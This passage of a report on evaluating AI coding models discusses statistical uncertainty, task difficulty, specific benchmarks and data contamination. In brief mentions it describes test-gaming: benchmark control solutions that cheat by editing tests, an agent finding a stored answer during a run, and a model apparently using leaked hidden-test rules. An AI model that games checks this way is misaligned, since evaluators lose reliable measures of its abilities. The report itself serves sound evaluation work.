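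Readers often have to work out these margins themselves. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for the purpose, researchers still mostly report scores without any margin of error. The margins they do report may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation methods produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

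### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running a model again takes much less work than writing another problem, and averaging several attempts reduces the error from variation between attempts. But averaging can't correct for a set that happens to contain unusually easy or hard problems.

Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of solving a problem is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The variance per problem is then 1/12 from the differences between problems plus 1/6 from the differences between attempts. With K attempts at each problem, it is

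1/12 + 1/(6K)

For a set of ten problems, the 95% margin of error is 31 points with one attempt per problem, 22 with four and 18 with a hundred. More attempts can't bring it below 17.9. Treating a hundred attempts at each of the ten problems as 1,000 independent results would give a margin of 3 points, which is far too small.

Some researchers instead set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, so that it gives nearly the same answer every time. Miller advises against this as a way to reduce error. In a true-or-false version of his example, the variation between attempts disappears, but the variance between problems rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as with a single ordinary attempt, and repeating the test no longer reduces it.

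The formula for the standard error also assumes that the problems are independent, which the parts of one assignment usually aren't. If the first part asks for a class representing a bank account and the later parts use that class, a mistake in the first part can make all the later parts fail. Parts that only share a topic usually aren't independent either. Suppose each assignment has m parts and the correlation between the results of any two of its parts is r. The variance of the average score is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as for independent problems.

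For example, the OCaml course at McGill had 53 tasks in ten assignments, or about five per assignment. If results on tasks in the same assignment had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average score would be about three times as large, and the 53 tasks would provide only as much information as 17 independent ones. The five attempts at each task don't count as separate results either. In that study, o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o in mastery was equivalent to two tasks.

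Miller measured this effect on two benchmarks using Anthropic's models. One has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The other has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the correction nearly doubled the standard error. Altered versions of one programming problem need the same correction, because three variations on a HumanEval problem mostly test the same skill and shouldn't count as three problems.

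### Comparing results problem by problem

Researchers can learn much more from a small set by comparing two models on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with school exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. The same difference would be stronger evidence that the second student is better if both had taken the same exam.

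Here is an invented result for two models on 164 problems:

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 74 | 24 |
| Model A fails | 8 | 58 |

Model A solves 98 of the 164 problems (60%) and model B solves 82 (50%). If the models had worked on separate sets of 164 problems, the margin of error for this 10-point difference would be 10.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But they worked on the same problems, and a paired comparison reduces the margin to 6.6 points. The 132 problems that both models solve or both fail don't help to decide which model is better. Of the other 32, model A solves 24 and model B solves 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 7 times in 1,000.

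Pairing and repeated runs work especially well together. The two models face the same easy and hard problems, so pairing removes much of the error due to the choice of problems. What remains is mostly variation between attempts, which repetition does reduce. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval, Wang calculated the smallest difference that would be statistically significant:

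| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 2 to 4 points |

Small sets of problems can separate models of similar ability, but only if researchers keep each model's result on every problem. Published scores usually give only the average, which doesn't show how two models did on the same problem.

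Pairing two models' results on the same problems shows which model does better on them, but not whether either has memorised the old problems. Testing for memorisation requires comparing one model's results on old and new problems, which can be paired only if each new problem has an old counterpart. Altered versions of old problems can be paired this way, as could exercises from a course whose teacher replaced each of last year's exercises with one of the same topic and difficulty. If a model solved only one of the two problems in a fifth of the pairs, detecting a drop of 10 points would take about 150 pairs, compared with 385 problems in each of two unrelated sets.

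## Should the tasks be short and familiar or long and realistic?

Short tasks make large experiments practical. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports 22,140 attempts at HumanEval+ problems, each producing one small function that a computer can check in seconds. The engineering tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) take much longer. Even the fastest model typically took 36 minutes per attempt, and at that rate 22,140 attempts would use about a year and a half of computer time. But few programmers spend their days writing small functions from complete descriptions, and a model that does this well may still be poor at changing a large program.

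### HumanEval after saturation

*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reports that current models solve more than 90% of HumanEval and MBPP problems on the first attempt. These benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to separate them.

Suppose two models each make one attempt at HumanEval's 164 problems, and the better one solves everything the weaker one solves plus a few more. It needs to solve at least six more for the difference to be statistically significant, because if two equally good models differed on five problems, one of them would solve all five about 6% of the time. If the weaker model already solves 159 problems (97%), only five are left, so no model can do significantly better.

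Researchers have kept using HumanEval anyway. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 studies of systems that divide programming work among several model-driven agents. Of the 52 studies that used a benchmark, 29 used HumanEval, 18 used MBPP and only 6 used the full SWE-bench. The count is weak evidence about what researchers choose today, because the main searches ended in June 2025 for peer-reviewed papers and in September for blogs, reports and other material, and many of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which still failed a fair number of HumanEval problems.

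However, new studies continued to use HumanEval throughout 2026, some for good reasons. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares 12 combinations of models and ways of organising agents. It uses HumanEval so that every combination has the same task descriptions, grading and software environment, which a collection of real ChatGPT conversations could not provide. The study's main focus is the complexity of the resulting code, which can differ even between programs that pass every test.

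HumanEval also still separates weak models. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2-16B-A3B scored 45.2% on HumanEval with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 92.0% with eight (pass@8). Problems that are hard enough for a model with one attempt can therefore be too easy when it has eight.

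### A hundred requests from professional engineers

ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, is close to the opposite of HumanEval. It comes from Toptal, a company that hires out freelance engineers and other specialists. Thirty-nine of Toptal's engineers helped write tasks, and 17 of them wrote the 100 that the company kept. Each task is to change an existing program, nearly always an open-source project that the task's writer knows well. The tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages.

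The task's author writes the request as a senior engineer would assign it to a colleague, stating what the change should achieve but not how to make it. The median request has 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The model has to find much of the missing information in the project. Vrdoljak and colleagues allow a task to depend on unwritten conventions that a reader could discover in the code, but not on facts that appear nowhere.

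The grading gives partial credit. A typical task has ten criteria with weights that add up to 1, and most of them test behaviour through the program's public functions. If wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and cᵢ the degree to which a solution meets it, from 0 to 1, the basic score is

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Two kinds of rule can lower this score. A blocker is an essential requirement, and failing it caps the score at a maximum such as 0.60. A gate is a condition that a project's maintainers would insist on, such as leaving the existing tests unchanged, and failing it reduces the score to zero. For example, a solution that meets criteria worth 0.85 would normally score 0.85, but it would score 0.60 if it failed a blocker with that cap and 0 if it failed a gate. Fourteen tasks have gates.

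Toptal checked the grading with solutions whose correct scores it knew in advance. The reference solution must score exactly 1, and the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment must score 0. Nearly half the tasks have additional control solutions. Of all the tasks, 35 have a different correct solution that must pass, 30 have a cheating solution that must fail, such as one that edits the tests, and 42 have a lazy solution that must score low. That leaves 65 tasks without a second correct solution to test whether the grading is too strict.

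Seven models attempted each task five times, working alone and without internet access:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Median minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 51 |
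| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 69 |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in about a quarter of its attempts and partial credit in most of the others, so its average score of about two thirds overstates the share of requests it completed. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts.

The choice of tasks causes most of the uncertainty. The scores' 95% margins are 3.3 to 5.5 points for a different set of similar tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points for new attempts at the same tasks. A paired comparison can't distinguish the top two models from each other, or the bottom three.

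How unfinished attempts are scored could also affect which model ranks first. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated any attempt that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. If those 27 had counted as zeros, the model's average would have been about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra. DeepSWE, the most similar earlier benchmark, counts agent timeouts as failures, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

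An employer can't use these scores to estimate what share of engineering work a model can do, because Toptal selected tasks that were difficult for leading models. This lowers scores, as with the LBPP problems in the previous section. Some low scores may also come from faulty grading. On the hardest task, which adds a new output format to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be extremely hard, or the tests may check for something no reasonable reader would infer. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of the graders but have not yet reported how often the graders reject correct work.

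Toptal also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the labour of experts and its paper concludes that tasks written by experts separate the leading models better than existing benchmarks do. The main evidence is that four models (the top two in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE but are spread across 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. However, DeepSWE's tasks are also original, so expert authorship alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The benchmarks differ in their grading and in the software around the models, and Vrdoljak and colleagues themselves describe the comparison as only indicative. Toptal released 24 of the tasks with their graders, so outsiders can examine those.

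### Tasks mined from private code

A company with its own software can get realistic tasks from it without commissioning new ones. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026; revised September 2026) describes a private suite of 256 tasks, 179 of them mined from four programs owned by the author's organisation. The other 77 are contest problems from LeetCode and AtCoder, published after the training cutoffs of the models in the study.

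Tasks mined from private code don't have public solutions, but their tests can still be written to confirm one particular change. Roughly 30 of the mined tasks have tests that import internal names, as the first tests for the castle assignment did. Arjmandi did not record which tasks these are, so the results can't be recalculated without them. The mined tasks also needed written descriptions. A language model rewrote or wrote from scratch all 179, and a second model and human spot checks found that 51 needed correction.

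Arjmandi built the suite to compare agent frameworks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each worked once in a framework from their own developer and once in a neutral one. To choose tasks, Arjmandi first ran all 256 with each model in its developer's framework:

| Result of the trial | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems passed | 132 |
| Both systems failed | 100 |
| Only one system passed | 24 |

So 91% of the tasks gave no information about which system was better. Some of the 100 joint failures may be due to the tests that import internal names. Arjmandi kept all 24 tasks on which the systems differed and added 28 from each of the other groups. These two models' solve rates in the main experiment, between 48.8% and 55.6%, therefore depend partly on this selection.

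On the 80 selected tasks, the developer's framework had a solve rate 1.25 percentage points lower than the neutral one with Claude and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. The 95% interval for Claude runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. At list prices, these two models cost between $2.88 and $5.07 per solved task. At that rate, a study with as many attempts as *Compound Prompt Constraints* would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

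### Course assignments lie in between

A course assignment usually takes more work than a HumanEval problem and much less than changing a large, unfamiliar program. Its description is complete and its tests run quickly. Many assignments, such as the OCaml homework, are also hard enough to be useful. Others are too easy. For example, several chatbots got full or nearly full marks on the first Tartu test.

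*CodeEval* (2026) offers a similar range without using a particular university's assignments. It has 602 Python problems written for a teaching-style evaluation, in 24 categories and at three levels of complexity. Fifteen models scored between 21.1% and 90.5%. The levels let a researcher drop the easy problems for a strong model and keep them for a weak one.

Larger assignments can test whether a model can build several parts that work together. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a project assignment with its own correctness tests. Volunteer developers then review the code using a questionnaire. The review can catch poor design that the tests miss, but people must review every program, so the method is hard to use with thousands of attempts.

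Most assignments still lack the large body of existing code that is normal in professional work. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) cites a finding that over 70% of functions in realistic projects depend on code outside themselves. The study uses 218 Python functions, many with such dependencies, from popular GitHub projects. This is a compromise, because each answer is still only one function but the model has to fit it into a program that someone else wrote. In the earlier study that this one partly replicates, models solved 31% to 90% of such tasks, depending on difficulty.

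Short tasks can also be hard, so a researcher who needs difficult tasks doesn't have to use ones that take an hour to attempt. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on 17 small pieces of finite element code, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a structure bends. The average scores ranged from 32.9% to 87.1%. Fourteen models solved a task about dividing a disc into triangles in all five attempts, but the 15 models solved a task about one specialised kind of element in only 4 of 75 attempts. *DevBench* (2026) asks models to complete realistic passages of code, and no model scores above 44%.

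### How an easy set and a hard set hide the same effect

Suppose a new prompt doubles a model's odds of solving any task. A model with a 50% chance has odds of 1, and doubling them to 2 gives it a chance of 67%. Here is what the same improvement does on three invented sets of tasks:

| Set | Old prompt | New prompt | Tasks needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 98% | 99% | About 2,400 |
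| Middling | 50% | 67% | About 130 |
| Too hard | 1% | 2% | About 2,400 |

The last column assumes one attempt per task with each prompt, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and the usual 5% significance level. With 100 tasks, the expected number of successes would rise from 98 to 99 on the easy set, or from 1 to 2 on the hard set. In both cases the researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that the new prompt makes no difference.

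Statisticians have a formula for this. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a standard model of school tests in which a task provides the information

I = a² · p(1 − p)

about a model's ability. Here p is the model's chance of success, and a measures how strongly success on the task depends on ability. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. For a given a, a task that a model solves half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that it solves 99% of the time.

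Hofmann and colleagues used this formula to give each language model questions that suited its ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they got more valid and steadier results than with randomly chosen questions, using only a fiftieth as many. But they estimated the questions' difficulty from the published results of 102 models. The author of a new set of assignments has no such results and must use trial runs to find the right difficulty.

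Silva and Perera's study shows that problems can be too easy or too hard to compare methods. They tested two ways of getting a model to check its own program. CodeSIM uses the sample tests in the problem. In DryRUN, their own method, the model invents inputs and works through them without running any code. With Gemini 3 Flash, both methods solved all 18 easy problems in every run, so those problems could not reveal a difference. On the 37 hard problems, CodeSIM solved 57.7% and DryRUN 49.6%, a gap of about three problems that might be chance. A small model with 7 billion parameters solved none of the hard problems with DryRUN, so those problems could not show whether the method helped it.

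Whether a set is too easy depends on the model as well as the tasks. In Arjmandi's experiment, GPT-5.5 solved all 19 contest problems with both frameworks, so its results showed no difference between them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 84.2% of the same problems with one framework and 60.5% with the other.

The grading method can also change how hard a set is in practice. With pass-or-fail grading, four of the seven models on ExpertCrowd-SWE would have scored between 1% and 4%, close to the scores on the hard set in the table. Partial credit raises their scores to between 32.2% and 40.0% and puts Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three, but someone has to decide how much each part of the solution is worth.

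A benchmark's maximum score can also create an apparent effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports that prompt requirements that help separately can do harm together. GPT-4o solved 79.3% of HumanEval+ with a plain prompt. Asking for the answer in XML, a structured text format, and stressing the importance of the task each raised the score. Adding the separate gains predicts 94.5% for the combination, whether the model is assigned a generic or an expert role. The actual scores were 86.0% and 87.8%, respectively, and the paper counts the shortfall as degradation.

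But both scores are well above that of the plain prompt, and no model in the study exceeded 91.5% with any prompt, so the predicted score may have been unattainable. The combinations with XML account for most of GPT-4o's average shortfall. The evidence of real harm is better for the smaller GPT-4o mini, which solved 82.9% with an urgent prompt alone and 73.2% with one combination of format, role and urgency. But this compares the best single requirement with the worst combination, which exaggerates the typical difference. The study drops its analysis of combinations for o3-mini because of ceiling effects.

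Repeating the test many times reduces chance variation, but it can't make up for a missing level of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If a benchmark has no tasks between 0.4 and 0.6, and a training method helps only with tasks in that range, the score won't change however often the model takes the test. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement can remain undetectable in this way whenever the range it affects is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap. They reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39% by adding three questions per benchmark, each rewritten from an existing one.

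### Choosing tasks for the question

A study of how a treatment changes a model's behaviour needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The tasks can be short and need not closely resemble real work, because the study compares results between two conditions. *More Than a Score* (2025) used such tasks to test how much detail a prompt needs. Because HumanEval was saturated, the study added short problems in scientific computing and in parallel computing, which runs several calculations at once. One model solved 86.6% of HumanEval but only 66.7% of one of the added sets, which left more room for a better prompt to raise the score.

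The researcher should use a trial to choose the tasks, then run both the old and new prompts on them afresh. Otherwise luck in the trial will affect the result. For example, a model may solve a task in only one of two trial attempts even though it nearly always solves it. If the trial also serves as the measurement for the old prompt, the new prompt will seem to improve performance on that task even if it has no effect. Arjmandi originally planned to use tasks with success rates between 25% and 75%. That range is sensible, but one attempt per system is not enough to identify such tasks.

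The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty, because it can change the effect being measured. In Arjmandi's experiment, Claude had nearly the same average score with both frameworks, but with its developer's framework it scored 9.0 points lower on the mined tasks and 23.7 points higher on the contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds up, a team that maintains a large program would choose the wrong framework by relying on a study with only contest problems.

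Differences between generations of models are another reason to include tasks hard enough that strong models fail some of them. Rudyk and colleagues found that elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made it worse, while Qwen models continued to benefit from some of them. They suggest that newer GPT models already do some of the reasoning that the prompts ask for. Good models still failed on the harder functions that they took from real projects, so GPT-4o's smaller gains there are less likely than on HumanEval to reflect a lack of room for improvement.

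To support a claim about professional work, a benchmark needs the same mix of routine and difficult tasks as that work. In a hypothetical example, models A and B both solve 95% of routine tasks, but A solves 60% of difficult tasks and B only 30%. On a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are routine, A leads by 91.5% to 88.5%. In a job where half the tasks are difficult, A would lead by 77.5% to 62.5%. A benchmark of only difficult tasks would exaggerate the gap to 30 points.

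Realistic tasks are not enough on their own. Each request in ExpertCrowd-SWE resembles something an engineer might be asked to do, but the benchmark is a selection of the hardest requests, so it doesn't reflect an engineer's working month. A team that wants to know how much of its work a model could take over should draw a random sample from its own recent requests, including the dull ones, and write proper tests for them. The model would probably score higher on that sample than on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

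If the purpose is instead to compare the strongest models, it makes sense to select hard tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that tasks far below the level of the best models stop separating them, so the useful tasks in a benchmark become the harder ones as models improve. One response is to make tasks much longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes 34 tasks that each give a model up to 20 hours to work, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error on a model's score could be as large as 17 points.

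For a small group testing a new prompt or tool, the cheapest sound design is probably a main experiment with a few hundred short tasks of medium difficulty, followed by a smaller one on realistic tasks. The second experiment may be too small to measure the effect precisely, but it could reveal a large reversal like the one in Arjmandi's results.

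## How long do new assignments stay unseen?

Whether an assignment is new to a model depends on the model's training cutoff. If a lecturer writes an assignment in March 2026, it is new to a model with a January cutoff, but a model with a June cutoff may have seen it. The same assignment can therefore inflate the later model's score without affecting the earlier one's.

This pattern also appears in benchmarks that publish a new edition every year. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces CoDeC, a contamination score that should be higher when a model relies on memorised material. For six models from three families, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower on editions too recent for the model to have seen than on older editions.

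A new assignment can end up in a model's training data within weeks. GPT-4's training data included part of HumanEval, even though its training cutoff came only two months after the benchmark was published. Some of that overlap may have come from material added after the cutoff.

Five years after HumanEval was published, some models can recite most of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes giving four public models several solved problems and one to solve, then letting them continue writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other HumanEval problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example". It exactly reproduced both the description and the reference solution for 96.3% of the benchmark, compared with 73.8% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. All four models are recent,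 so a benchmark's age alone doesn't determine how much of it a model has memorized. How the developer chooses and filters training data probably matters a great deal.

If every recited problem counts as a failure, ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%. That is far too low an estimate of its ability, because a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it.

### How assignments stop being new

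New assignments are most obviously exposed when researchers publish them with their paper. Matton and colleagues released LBPP with its solutions in 2024 and admitted that they saw no reason why it wouldn't leak into training data as HumanEval and MBPP had. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, removed eight tasks in version 4.0, two of them because solutions had become public.

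*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for traces of Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. Rules that seemed to come only from those tests appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A language model identified these cases, and some may not be leaks. In the published example, the tested model listed the vocal ranges that the tests check in a four-part chorale. Similar ranges appear in harmony textbooks, so it may have learned them there.

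University assignments can leak even if no research paper publishes them, because teachers reuse them and each new class writes correct solutions that someone can post. *Dodona* (2022), about an online platform for programming courses, describes a Python problem first set in a supervised test in 2020–21, where all but two students submitted unique solutions. When teachers reused it as coursework the next year, several groups of four or more students handed in almost the same program. Students can share solutions more easily at home, so the comparison doesn't show that the old solutions had leaked.

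Nobody seems to have measured what share of course assignments have solutions online. *Mossad* (2020), a study of how to evade plagiarism detectors, notes that GitHub often has complete solutions to university assignments. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) lists a dozen GitHub repositories that staff on two Purdue University courses compare with students' work, and says that other repositories with a single solution are not uncommon. But the problems come from Kattis, a public website, so the list is weak evidence about assignments that only enrolled students can read. A teacher can ask GitHub to remove a posted solution, but this won't remove it from training data that a developer has already collected.

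An assignment can also reach a developer when someone sends it to a commercial model. Programming tools add to this risk. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, reports in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it trained the model on trillions of tokens of data about how users and agents work with code. If a student or researcher solves an assignment in such an editor, the developer may receive the solution along with the description.

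### A private benchmark that leaked

Cursor also has an internal benchmark, CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as using tasks from real sessions in the editor. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record requests they made to a model and use the code changes they eventually submitted as the answers. The tasks come from internal code, which reduces the risk of contamination, and the company refreshes them every two to three months.

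Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to its 2026 announcement, Cursor said that "an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase was accidentally included in training" and that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. It said the exact impact was unclear and left out the model's CursorBench score. It had removed the data for future models and was preparing a larger update to the benchmark. Cursor later reported that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1.

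A snapshot of the code can contain the answers because changes the company accepts become part of the codebase. For tasks whose changes came after the snapshot, the model would still have been trained on the surrounding files and names. Cursor hasn't said how many tasks have changes that came before the snapshot and how many have changes that came after.

Nobody had published any of the tasks. The leak is known only because Cursor reported it. Outsiders could see neither the benchmark nor the training data, so they would have had great difficulty discovering it themselves.

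### What a held-out set protects against

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) divide contamination into five types and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one of them. Here are the types, with invented examples from programming:

| Type | What reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, in any wording | A student posts the assignment and a solution |
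| Derivative | The material the task came from | The model trained on the textbook exercise that the lecturer adapted |
| Temporal | A later event that settles the answer | The task requests a new feature, and the project's programmers later add it |
| Distributional | Many tasks of the same kind | The model trained on hundreds of ticket price exercises |
| Acquired | An answer found during the test | An agent finds the solution in a forgotten folder |

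The Cursor leak fits the derivative type, since the model trained on the code the company had used to make the tasks. Distributional contamination includes soft contamination, which can affect an assignment on the day someone writes it. Acquired contamination depends on the run, so benchmark developers can't rule it out for everyone who uses their benchmark.

Secrecy also has a practical cost, because the owners have to run every evaluation themselves.

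### Files, markers and contracts

OpenAI recommended in February 2026 that benchmark publishers protect their files with passwords and that developers strictly honor canary strings. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that marks a document for exclusion from training. A password takes almost no effort to add and stops programs that only collect web pages, but anyone who opens the file can post its contents elsewhere.

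Canary strings work only if developers exclude the documents that contain them, and developers have a poor record of doing so. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. This proves that the developers didn't exclude every document containing the string, but the models may not have trained on the tasks themselves, because the string also appeared in blog posts about evaluation. A canary string also fails when someone copies a problem without it, as a student who posts only a solution would.

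A researcher who uses a commercial model can look for a data retention agreement. A promise not to train on prompts is useful, but a developer that keeps the prompts could still use them to choose between versions of its next model. An agreement to delete them immediately is better, although the researcher usually can't check that the developer complies. Running a downloadable model on one's own computers avoids sending the assignments to a developer, but this excludes the strongest models.

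### Replacing old tasks with newer ones

A benchmark's makers can keep adding new tasks instead of protecting existing ones. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated this for tasks taken from GitHub. Its software started with about 450,000 code changes linked to issues and kept those that met conditions such as including tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project. The software accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the programmers' fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. This produced 21,336 Python tasks, of which 294 formed the first benchmark.

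As a precaution, the public leaderboard marks a model's score as potentially contaminated if any issue predates the model's release. In the first comparison, nine of the 13 entries used models released after 1 March 2025, so their January tasks counted as suspect. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on tasks from March and April, with a success rate of 26.7% instead of 31.1%. That difference could be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

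Badertdinov and colleagues also compared the new tasks with SWE-bench Verified. These are average success rates over five runs, in per cent:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 |

These gaps suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. Alone, they are weak evidence, because people selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks for being solvable, whereas some SWE-rebench tasks may be badly described or impossible, according to the project page. Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 avoids this problem because both were tested on the same tasks. The newer version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on the fresh tasks. Contamination or tuning to the benchmark could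 explain this, but so could a real improvement that helped only with the older kind of task.

Automation lowers the quality of the tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a task's tests were fair, and it agreed with human labels 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. Making replacements by hand would give better tasks, but the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the repeated work prohibitively expensive. Replacement also makes scores harder to compare over time, because one model may be tested on May's tasks and another on August's.

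Benchmarks can also stop adding new problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition problems, was updated quarterly until its last public set, for July to September 2025. SWE-rebench, by contrast, was still adding tasks in autumn 2026. Andriushchenko (2026) put its collection at 860 Python tasks in June, with new ones every month.

Old tasks can still be useful for training. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) releases 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages for both training and evaluation. Developers who train a model on these tasks can no longer use them as an unseen test of that model.

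### Secrecy against inspection

Matton and colleagues decided against keeping LBPP private, objecting that nobody can examine a model's failures on a hidden set and that users have to trust the quality of its tasks and grading. Because new models were appearing so quickly, they also thought an open set would be more useful and trustworthy, even if it later leaked. Outsiders could find the mistakes in HumanEval's reference solutions only because OpenAI had published those solutions, which supports the concern about quality.

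*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, published in July 2026, makes its tasks, tests, reference solutions and grading software public, so the tests are hidden only from an agent while it is working on a task. The paper criticises CursorBench because outsiders can't inspect its mix of tasks or rule out a bias towards Cursor's own agent.

To limit contamination, the Tencent team rewrites each task as a short, informal request from an imaginary colleague, leaving out the cause of the problem and the fix. A web search for the request should not lead to the original discussion. Of the 80 programming tasks, 34 come from real changes to open-source projects, and the other 46 are not based on public code. The team plans to replace exposed versions with new ones and can add canary strings to detect later copying.

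Rewriting the request makes it harder for an agent to look up the answer, but it gives less protection against a model remembering the answer from training. Models have recalled details of SWE-bench fixes from vague fragments of an issue, so they might also recognise some of the 34 real changes. The Tencent team acknowledges this risk and says later models may train on the released files. The rewritten requests are now public alongside their solutions, so their protection depends on how often new versions appear.

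*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard, for either kind of benchmark, come with an audit trail. The trail should report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, how much uncertainty remains, and separate scores for any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a private benchmark, but disclosed nothing about its composition. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI published the findings of its two SWE-bench audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, others could have recalculated scores on the sound tasks.

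Much of an audit trail can be public while the tasks stay secret. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends protecting the tasks but publishing information about methods, evaluators and contamination checks. It also says evaluators should be independent of the companies they evaluate. Without independent evaluators, an audit trail for a private benchmark is only the owner's account of its own work.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) also proposes keeping tasks secret temporarily. Developers would submit fixed versions of their models before the organisers revealed any tasks. The organisers would run all the models with the same software and then publish everything. Beforehand, they would publish a hash of the sealed task file, a short code calculated from its contents, which anyone could later recalculate to check that nobody had changed the tasks. The drawback is that each set of tasks can serve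 as a sealed exam only once.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, makes leaked questions easier to replace by generating its 1,200 private questions from a secret key. A new key produces new questions. This works less well for programming assignments, because changing the numbers in an assignment often leaves the required program almost the same.

### Publishing part of the set

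The usual compromise is to publish some of the tasks and hold back the rest, as Toptal did with ExpertCrowd-SWE. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the public tasks, and a model that does much better on those than on the private ones has probably benefited from their publication. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, compares results on public and private tasks for 47 model configurations. The two sets of results had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out for doing much better on the public tasks.

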